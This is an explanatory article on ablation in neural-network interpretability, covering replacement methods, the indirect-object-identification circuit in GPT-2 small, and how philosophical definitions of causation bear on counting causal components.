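# Ablation in neural networks: locating causal components, and how masking distorts their number

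## What it means to ablate part of a network

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a trained neural network does by removing it and seeing what changes. A researcher runs the network on an input, then runs it again on the same input while overwriting the output of one part so that it no longer carries its usual information. The researcher attributes the change in behaviour to the missing part. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a model's outputs, relies heavily on this method. Engineers also use the term "ablation study" for dropping a design choice and retraining a system without it, whereas interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network after training and keep its weights fixed.

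In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. The right answer is "Mary" and the obvious wrong one is "John", so success can be measured by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To measure how much one attention head contributes, such as head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), researchers run the prompt again but replace that head's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average output on other prompts. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 3.0, to use invented figures, the head contributed 0.5 on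 this prompt. In practice, researchers average over many prompts.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of its 12 layers in turn reads from that list and adds to it. Each layer has an attention half and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half. The attention half contains 12 heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones. The MLP half, also called the MLP layer, works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits. A researcher can remove a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' values), and "component"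 or "unit" can refer to any of these.

A head can be removed cleanly because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions. Zeroing one head deletes its term and leaves the others unchanged, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the general form of this operation a hard intervention, in which a constant replaces the rule that computes a variable and every other rule in the model stays the same. Those other rules may still produce different results, because components further along receive an altered residual stream, and whatever they do in response becomes part of the measured effect.

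An ablation can also easily remove the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, which deletes part of every head. Huang ran the faulty version and a corrected one on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

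### Single, joint and conditional effects

Let F be the measure of behaviour, here the average logit difference, and let M be the full model. For any set S of components, write

v(S) = F(M) − F(M∖S)

where M∖S is the model with everything in S ablated. So v(S) is what the removal of S costs. It is zero for the empty set, and negative when the removal improves the score, which does happen.

The *single effect* of a component a is v({a}), the drop in performance when a alone is removed. The *joint effect* of a group S is v(S), the drop when the whole group is removed together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 2.57 on its prompts, and that ablating the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output lowers it to 2.29. The joint effect of the three heads is therefore 0.28, about 11% of the total. The effect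 is small, even though these heads do the final copying, because other heads take over.

The *conditional effect* of b given S is the further cost of removing b once S has already gone:

v(b | S) = v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S)

Suppose that removing component a lowers a network's score by 2, removing b lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5. Then removing b lowers the score by 3 once a is gone, and removing a lowers it by 4 once b is gone. The effect of removing a component can therefore depend on what else is missing, so a report of the effect should specify this. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that an influential scheme for judging explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. They note that this assumption often fails in transformers because heads interact through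 the residual stream and later components compensate for lost ones.

### Why researchers ablate groups

Testing heads one at a time is feasible in a small model. The number of runs is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, which is 144 for GPT-2 small. Huang's whole experiment, including controls, took 199 seconds without a graphics card. Large models have thousands of heads, and testing individual neurons takes many runs even in GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 of them in its MLP layers. Testing heads singly also leaves out combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups. Testing every group is infeasible, so researchers choose some to test, usually because the members behave alike or sit in the same layer.

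The other motive is that removing a single component often has a tiny effect. Huang had GPT-2 small continue a repeated list of four words and measured the log-probability of the right word in nats (natural-log units). Removing the five strongest heads one at a time lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. For heads drawn at random, the average drop was 0.029 nats, or about 3%, and in some draws of five, removal slightly raised the log-probability on average. In the model that *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines, removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which is one answer out of 40.

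Components that have little effect when removed one at a time can have a large effect when removed together. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well at their naming task after losing any one MLP layer other than the first, but could not do the task at all when they removed all eleven later MLP layers together. Someone who had tested the layers only one at a time would have judged all eleven unimportant to the task.

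### The indirect object identification circuit

The naming task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Every prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops where the recipient's name should come. A person can solve it by listing the names, removing the one that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher on average than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

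Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour back from the logits. They first looked for attention heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that feed into those. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
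| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
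| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model, more when the name movers are gone |

Induction heads occur well beyond this task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them as heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. In the IOI task, their output mainly marks where the repeated name first appeared.

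A *circuit* is a set of components like this, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a circuit by ablating every head outside it, leaving the MLP layers running, and measuring how well the remaining network performs. This performance is the circuit's score, written F(C) for a circuit C.

*Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, which means the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference.

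*Completeness* is harder to satisfy. Imagine a model with two identical routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. A circuit that lists only one route is perfectly faithful but omits the other. The omission shows up only when the listed route is ablated in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then has no route left, while the full model still has the other. Wang and colleagues therefore require the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, so that the circuit responds to ablation as the full model does.

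The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so only a sample was tested. The gap was small when K was a random subset or all the heads in one role. A greedy search, which added components to K one at a time to widen the gap, found sets where it reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several roles, with no obvious pattern. They show that the circuit, the best known in the field, is incomplete, although it is reasonably faithful.

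### From brain lesions to ablated units

Neuroscientists used this reasoning, and had problems with it, long before anyone ablated an attention head. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces the approach to Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century. Its most famous twentieth-century case is the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after surgery removed most of his hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied him, and the field concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories.

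*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes the Sprague effect, in which one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or wholly restores it. An experimenter who made only the first lesion would wrongly conclude that the region was necessary for the behaviour. Attribution errors also appear in simulations where the true contributions are known. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* used the injuries of 581 stroke patients to simulate functions that depended on chosen brain areas. Methods that assessed one area at a time credited several areas with substantial contributions even when only one contributed.

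Allen Newell borrowed the word "ablation" from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Unit-by-unit ablation of trained image classifiers came much later. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) took a network with 30 hidden units that read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, and removed the 20 units of its first layer one at a time. Removing the least important units they describe lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points, and removing the most important one lowered it by 44.5. They also removed units in pairs. Some pairs did more damage than the two single effects added together, which they took as a sign that both units had stored the same features. In VGG-19, a much larger classifier, they ablated filters in groups of up to a quarter of a layer. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported more than 50,000 attention head ablations across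 34 transformers, and compared their approach to studying patients with an injury to one part of the brain.

Fakhar and Hilgetag combined the two traditions in a tiny network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. For most of its neurons, silencing that neuron alone made almost no difference. Neuron 0 was one of these. It had a connection looping back to itself, and cutting that loop did more damage than cutting any other connection. Yet removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections including the loop, did almost no damage. All of these measurements are correct, but nobody could tell from them whether neuron 0 matters.

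### From a cost to a count

A measured v(S) is better evidence that a group of components matters than of how many parts are responsible for the behaviour. If removing a group damages the behaviour, and removing comparable groups does not, then the behaviour depended on something the group was doing. Researchers hedge even this conclusion. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which switches off sets of heads in reasoning models, treats a large effect only as evidence that the set is necessary when removal is total. Huang places an effect larger than that of matched controls on the third rung of a five-rung ladder, below a contribution specific to the task and well below an account of what the heads compute.

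Ablation gives much weaker support for claims about how many components are involved. The joint effect of ablating a group is a single number, which doesn't show how much each member contributes. A group of ten heads with a joint effect of 3 might contain ten equal contributors, or one head that produces the whole effect and nine that contribute nothing. The size of the effect also doesn't show how much of the mechanism the group contains. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five clearest induction heads in each of several models and destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the capability, depending on the model. The lower figure doesn't establish that those five heads hardly matter in that model, because the rest of the network may be compensating for their loss.

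The count of 26 heads in the IOI circuit depends partly on how the heads were selected. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition and previous-token heads, and two each of the induction and duplicate-token heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. To justify the full list, they showed that each of the 26 heads changes the logit difference by at least 1% once a suitably chosen set of other heads in the circuit is removed. Ablating heads one at a time would not reveal this conditional effect. But they chose the eight backup heads by keeping those whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, and a different one could have produced a different total.

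## What the removed part is replaced with

The layers after an ablated component still take a value as input where its output used to be, so a researcher has to replace that output with something. Common replacements are zero, an average output, and the component's output on another prompt. Depending on which is used, the same component can appear to account for all of a behaviour or none of it.

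Let c(x) be the component's normal output on a prompt x, and let M(x, r) be the model's output when r replaces c(x). Let X and X′ be prompts drawn independently from the same set, and let E be the average over them.

| Method | Replacement r | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The cost of silencing the component |
| Mean ablation | E[c(X′)] | The cost of holding it at its average |
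| Resample ablation | c(X′) | The cost of giving it the output that belongs to a random other prompt |
| Counterfactual ablation | c(π(x)), where π(x) is a partner prompt that differs from x in a chosen respect | Whether it carries the information that differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal ablation | r\* = the r that minimises E[L(M(X, r), M(X))] | The least the model can lose when the component has no information about the prompt |

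Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Their loss L measures how much the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

### One neuron under five methods

Take an invented neuron in a model that does the IOI task. In half of the prompts the repeated name is the one that came first, and the neuron's activation is 6. In the other half the repeated name is the one that came second, and the activation is 10. The intact model has a logit difference of 7 on both kinds of prompt. Suppose that holding the neuron at a fixed value has these results:

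| Value held | Logit difference, first name repeated | Logit difference, second name repeated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose also that no other constant does better than 9.

Zero ablation makes this neuron look essential, with an effect of 7, the entire logit difference, because it removes both the difference between 6 and 10 and the steady activation that the later layers also rely on. The neuron's activation never falls below 6 on these prompts. Zero would be a reasonable way to represent "no information" in a network trained with dropout, which zeroes random units during training, because the later layers have then learned to treat a zero as a missing value. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same work over many units, which makes behaviour harder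 to localise.

Mean ablation sets the neuron to 8, and the effect is 3. This is less drastic, but 8 is also a value that the neuron never takes. The average of two clusters can fall in the gap between them, and later layers may respond oddly to such a value. If everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared distance, the mean would be the best possible constant. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice. The mean can also leak information. Researchers usually compute a separate mean for each position in the prompt, and if only one prompt is long enough to have a twentieth token, the "mean" at position 20 is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson pool the later positions to avoid this.

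Resampling gives the neuron a value of 6 or 10 at random. Half the time the value matches the prompt and nothing changes, and half the time the logit difference falls from 7 to 3, so the average effect is 2. The method's main advantage is that the neuron normally takes both values. But a wrong value both removes the correct information and signals to the later layers that the other name was repeated, so part of the measured effect comes from that false signal.

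The result of counterfactual ablation depends on the partner prompt. If the partner has different names in the same pattern, the neuron's value does not change and its effect is 0. If the partner repeats the other name, the effect is 4. Both results are correct, but a researcher who saw only the first would call the neuron idle. Published work on this task uses different partners: Li and Janson put in random distinct names, while Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, swap the giver and the recipient. A counterfactual replacement also depends on the original prompt, so it can pass on useful information. Li and Janson therefore class it as only a partial ablation. Many behaviours have no obvious partner prompt.

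Optimal ablation holds the neuron at 9, where the effect is only 1. There is no formula for the best constant in a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. The best constant depends on what else is removed, so a researcher who ablates a group has to fit new constants for that group. A joint effect measured this way therefore differs from the single effects both in which parts are removed and in the values that replace them.

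All five methods replace a component's normal value in an otherwise normal run. Denoising does the reverse, restoring a component's normal value in a corrupted run, and it can give different results when several components perform the same function.

### Lost information and false information

A measured effect therefore mixes two kinds of harm. The model loses the component's information about the prompt, which Li and Janson call *deletion*, and it receives a replacement value that may disrupt the later layers, which they call *spoofing*. A spoofed value can make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it can conflict with the other components' outputs and push the later layers into a state that never arose in training.

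The paper's smallest example has two inputs and a classifier that depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69 nats). If the component receives the value that belongs to the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The same information is missing in both cases, so all the loss above 0.69 comes from the false signal. The inserted value is an ordinary one for this component, so spoofing can occur even without strange activations.

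Li and Janson also prove that no method that removes all of a component's information about the prompt can give a smaller effect than optimal ablation. The loss from a random replacement, such as a resampled value, is an average of the losses from using each possible value as a constant, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so their losses cannot be lower either. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than these alternatives do, so any effect beyond the optimal one must come from the replacement.

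They measured this excess in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately.

| Method | Average loss from ablating one component | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
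| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the effect under zero ablation and two thirds of the effect under mean ablation came from the replacement. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same effect for the median component, but their average effects differ by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap. Zero ablation also matched the counterfactual ranking much less closely than the other methods did, which matters when choosing which components to list.

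The optimal figure can instead be too low. It measures how much worse the model performs when a component's output is replaced with the most helpful constant the experimenter can find. Li and Janson accept that such a constant may bring in mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely in a complex task, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a reason to doubt that argument, since they are spare mechanisms of this kind. A small optimal effect shows that the model can manage without the component's information, but the intact model may still have been using it.

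Even natural-looking replacements risk damage from activations that never normally occur in the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, and one prompt gives the point (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore a combination that never occurs naturally, even though each value does. Patching enough pairs will eventually produce such a point unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes. Li and Janson argue more broadly that nearly every intervention inside a network creates an impossible combination, because the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one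 neuron's value.

Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with the unnatural activation. If v is the unnatural part of the change and W is the next weight matrix, v doesn't affect that matrix's output when Wv = 0. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call it "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use, which can produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted, but for the wrong reason. They found unnatural activations under three popular intervention methods, but this alone does not show that studies using those methods reached wrong conclusions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses cases with known answers to score methods for detecting pernicious divergence.

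### Replacing many parts at once

The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments on groups of components than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared three replacements on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Replacing the components of a small circuit changed the model's prediction in 81% of cases under zero ablation, 74% under mean ablation and 75% under resampling. When Oskin instead kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling.

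In the second test, zero ablation can make a circuit look more self-sufficient than it is, just as it exaggerated the importance of the invented neuron. Most of what this model's components write at a given position lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these negative contributions, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

Li and Subramani provide the main evidence that the choice of replacement often matters little. They found circuits for six tasks in each of five models, with up to four billion parameters, then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. Across the 180 combinations, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. These circuits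 usually contain dozens of heads and MLP layers, or hundreds to thousands of neurons. Removing so much at once probably does similar damage whatever replaces it, and accuracy changes only when the damage changes an answer. The result supports comparisons between large groups, but gives much less assurance about a list of individually important heads, where Li and Janson found that the methods disagreed.

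### A value in the wrong place

Even zero ablation requires care about where the zero goes. An attention layer in GPT-2 small computes

output = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₂W₁₂

where zₕ is the list of 64 numbers that head h produces, and Wₕ is that head's part of the output projection, the matrix that turns those numbers into an update to the 768-number residual stream. Ablating head 3 means setting z₃ to zero. The faulty code in the audit by Huang instead set 64 of the 768 entries in the finished sum to zero, which left most of head 3's work in place.

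This is why the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated results. They differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared heads in the top five. The mistake is easy to make because the faulty code runs without errors and returns a plausible ranking. Huang's remedy is to test before the experiment that the code changes only the chosen head's slice of the projection's input.

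The top five heads for continuing a repeated list in the corrected ranking are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. This is also odd, because induction heads normally do this kind of copying, yet none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit is among the five, and four of the five are in the first two layers. One possible explanation is that early heads supply a steady signal that much of the network relies on, as the invented neuron does, so zeroing them causes general damage. Huang acknowledges that zeroing creates activations that never occurred in training, and did not repeat the experiment with means or resampled values.

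### Deleting weights and patching activations

Some researchers ablate a component by editing its weights, which removes it from every run of the network. Others patch its activation during a single run, replacing it with the value from another prompt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that these experiments measure different quantities, which diverge when several components carry the same information.

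Khemais considers a network that chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score:

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is how active component i is on prompt x, βᵢ is how much each unit of that activity moves the score, and s₀(x) is everything else. Take a prompt A with a positive score and a prompt B with a negative one, both correct. The change in B's score is then

- βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)) when component i's activation is patched from A into B
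- −βᵢαᵢ(B) when component i is deleted.

The effect of patching depends on the difference between the component's activity on the two prompts, and the effect of deletion depends on its level on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Suppose s₀ is 0 and there are two components, each with a β of 1 and an activity of 1 on A and −0.5 on B. The score is then 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component into B raises B's score by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either component on B raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, which leaves the answer the same. A researcher would therefore find two components that can each control the decision by patching, but none that the decision needs by deleting.

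The two experiments in the example differ because of what replaces the removed part, not because one edits weights and the other edits activations. Patching inserts a value from another prompt, which is counterfactual ablation, while deletion inserts nothing, which is zero ablation. Khemais also proves that deleting a direction from one component's output weights gives exactly the same result, at every point in the network, as removing that direction from the component's activation during the run. In tests on five networks, the two methods never differed by more than 0.000008 logits.

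The theory assumes that the components' contributions add up, that they occupy only a few directions in activation space, that deleting some components leaves the rest unchanged, and that the decision depends on a linear function of the total. The proofs do not use the assumption about directions. The assumption that the rest stay unchanged fails in real transformers when a head is deleted, because the MLP in the same layer takes that head's output as input, so its own output changes too.

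Khemais tested how much this matters on five small transformers. Each prompt listed three key-value pairs, then gave a marker and a token, and the network had to produce the right value. The token was the key itself under marker A, but under marker B it was a stand-in, and the network had to reverse a fixed substitution to recover the key before looking up the value. Khemais found the components that carried this conditional rule and deleted every possible combination of them, for a total of 39 configurations across the five networks. The measured interaction was the gap, in logits, between the theory's predicted score and the edited network's actual score. The larger this gap, the less often the theory predicted the network's answer (a rank correlation of −0.83).

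An earlier analysis of 14 of these configurations suggested that the theory works when the interaction is below about 7 logits and fails when it is above about 10. Nine of the 39 configurations violated this cutoff, including six of the 25 that were not used to choose it. The size of the interaction therefore indicates which ablations to trust more, but does not give a threshold for trusting them. The networks are also tiny, with four layers and a vocabulary of ten tokens. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion paper, extends the analysis to components in different layers. Over 1,440 measurements on the same networks, the median total interaction was 0.30 logits, but the part between layers had a median of 0.59. The between-layer part often partly cancelled the interactions within layers, so a small total can hide larger effects.

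The "conditional collapse" of the title happens when an ablation removes the rule that separates A from B and leaves the rest working. The network then treats both kinds of prompt the same way, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Deleting a single head made one network reverse the substitution even under marker A. It gave the resulting wrong answer on 93% of A prompts while still getting 96% of B prompts right. Deleting the same head together with its layer's MLP made the network use the token's face value under both markers. It answered 99.7% of A prompts correctly and gave the face-value wrong answer on 97.7% of B prompts. Someone who tested only A prompts would conclude that the head was essential by itself and that removing the head and the MLP together did no harm.

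### What a count depends on

Researchers usually count causes by setting a threshold and listing the components whose effects exceed it. For the same network, this list can change with the ablation method. If the threshold is an effect of 1.5 on the logit difference, the invented neuron counts as a cause under zero, mean and resample ablation, but not under optimal ablation. Under counterfactual ablation, it counts as a cause with only one of the two kinds of partner prompt.

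Results for the IOI circuit depend on the same choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the circuit's faithfulness was lower when the heads outside it were replaced with resampled values than with means, and that it rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means. The paper argues that the original researchers might have settled on a different circuit if they had used another method. Li and Janson looked for a better circuit no larger than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best they found had a loss only 29% lower, so the hand-made circuit looks close to the best for its size. Under the other methods, they found circuits with fewer connections and a loss about 85% lower.

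The metric also affects the count. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right, and ablating a head can make the right word much less probable without changing the model's answer, so accuracy misses heads that log-probability detects. The count depends too on whether the researcher compares the ablated model's predictions with the right answers or with the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson describe a component that adds noise, altering individual predictions without making them better or worse on average. Its effect shows up only in the comparison with the intact model.

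Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how much the circuits overlapped. Heads and MLP layers that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one prompt. For individual neurons, the figure was 4%. Nearly all the neurons that matter on a given prompt therefore matter on fewer than half of the task's prompts, so a list of the neurons that matter across the task would leave them out.

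The count of 26 heads for the IOI task likewise depends on measuring the logit difference, using prompts built from a few templates, and replacing each removed head's output with its average over similar prompts with random names.

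## Different ways to count causes

After choosing an ablation method, a metric and a set of prompts, a researcher still has to decide what counts as a cause. A component might count because the behaviour fails without it, because it can produce the behaviour alone, or because it contributed to the behaviour. These criteria can give different totals for the same network. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated the same choice, using simple cases about fires, thrown rocks and votes. Most of those cases have close counterparts in neural networks.

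### The but-for test

The simplest definition is that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. David Hume gave a version of it in 1748, the philosopher David Lewis made it precise in 1973, and courts use it. It tests for *actual causation*, the causation of particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts this with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" on one prompt is a question about actual causation, while an attention head's average effect over many prompts supports a general claim.

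Ablating one component is a but-for test. If the model stops answering "Mary" when a researcher removes an attention head, that head was a but-for cause of the answer.

An event is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome fails without it, and *sufficient* if it brings about the outcome without the other candidates. In a wet forest, a fire might need both a lightning strike and a dropped match to start. Each is then necessary, but only the two together are sufficient. The same is true in a network when a neuron fires only if two heads both send it a signal. A group of components is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, which is what the faithfulness test for a circuit checks.

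### Overdetermination and preemption

In a dry forest, lightning or a match alone is enough to start a fire. If both occur, neither passes the but-for test, because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred. This is *overdetermination*, where an effect has two or more causes that are each sufficient. The equivalent in a network is a *duplicate pair*, two units that can each produce the full output of 8 alone. Removing one leaves the output at 8, and removing both reduces it to 0.

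In *preemption*, one sufficient cause acts and stops another from acting. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a bank that refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, and therefore never checks her credit. Her credit is bad, so the bank would have refused her anyway.

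The IOI circuit contains preemption, because the backup heads take over the copying when a researcher ablates the name movers. Philosophers had been drawing almost the same case for decades in "neuron diagrams", which Lewis popularised. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which a backup neuron would have produced the effect if the main one had not fired.

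Removing just one event doesn't change the outcome in either the dry forest or the bottle example. But the lightning and the match both helped burn the forest, while Billy's rock did nothing to the bottle.

### Causes under a contingency

In 2001 the computer scientists Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that handles both cases. The test is whether the outcome depends on the event under some *contingency*, a situation in which certain other facts differ from the actual ones. The fire depends on the match under the contingency that lightning did not strike, so the match is a cause, and the lightning is a cause by the same reasoning.

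Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, state the definition for a model made of variables and equations. The event X = x is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. The variables divide into a path, along which X acts on the outcome, and a background. For some setting of the background, (a) changing X removes the outcome, and (b) leaving X alone keeps the outcome, even if one resets any of the path variables to the values they really had.
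3. X = x has no unnecessary parts. Suzy's throwing and sneezing is not a cause if her throwing is enough.

Condition 2b excludes Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would depend on Billy, so his throw satisfies 2a. But in reality, Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. Holding that fact fixed in the scenario where Suzy doesn't throw leaves the bottle whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails 2b.

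This works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hits. If the only variables are the two throws and the shattering, the equations are the same as for the dry forest, and Billy counts as a cause. Halpern (2014) accepts in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the definition determines only whether A caused B in a given model, and that people can still disagree about which model to use. The same is true of neural networks, where a researcher who describes a network by its heads uses different variables from one who describes it by its neurons.

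Halpern's stricter 2015 revision lets a contingency hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives without her throw. In the dry forest, removing only the match or only the lightning does not prevent the fire, whichever variables are held at their actual values, so neither is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and each is *part* of it.

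In a network, freezing means ablating the name movers while holding the backup heads at the outputs they gave in the intact run. Any resulting loss then reflects what the name movers did, without the backups' response. However, this combination of activations would not arise naturally, a difficulty that Grant and colleagues raise about interventions in general. Chockler and Halpern face a similar difficulty, since a contingency in which Billy throws with perfect aim and misses contradicts the story. They suggest that one may want to disallow such contingencies.

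### Eleven votes

Contingencies also give a measure of how much an event mattered. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. An event that is not a cause has responsibility 0. Their main example is an election with eleven voters and two candidates.

| Question | Winner takes it 11–0 | Winner takes it 6–5 |
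|---|---|---|
| How many voters could have changed the result alone? | 0 | 6 |
| How many must switch sides to change the result? | 6 | 1 |
| How many votes guarantee the win, however the others vote? | 6 | 6 |
| How many voters contributed to the win? | 11 | 6 |
| What is each contributor's responsibility? | 1/6 | 1 |

In an 11–0 vote, one voter switching sides makes it 10–1, so no single vote is necessary for the outcome. All eleven voters still count as causes, because if five of the others had switched, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. The number of other votes that must change first, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. In a 6–5 vote every supporter is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1.

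"How many causes?" therefore has several right answers at 11–0, including none, six and eleven. Halpern's 2015 definition gives 462, one joint cause for each possible group of six voters. Responsibility doesn't settle the count either, because the voters' values don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 at 11–0 and to 6 at 6–5. Responsibility roughly matches how people allocate it, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016). Chockler and Halpern also recommend it as a measure of fault tolerance, because a component with responsibility 1 is a single point of failure. Each unit of the duplicate pair has responsibility 1/2 for the output of 8, because one change, the loss of the other unit, makes it essential.

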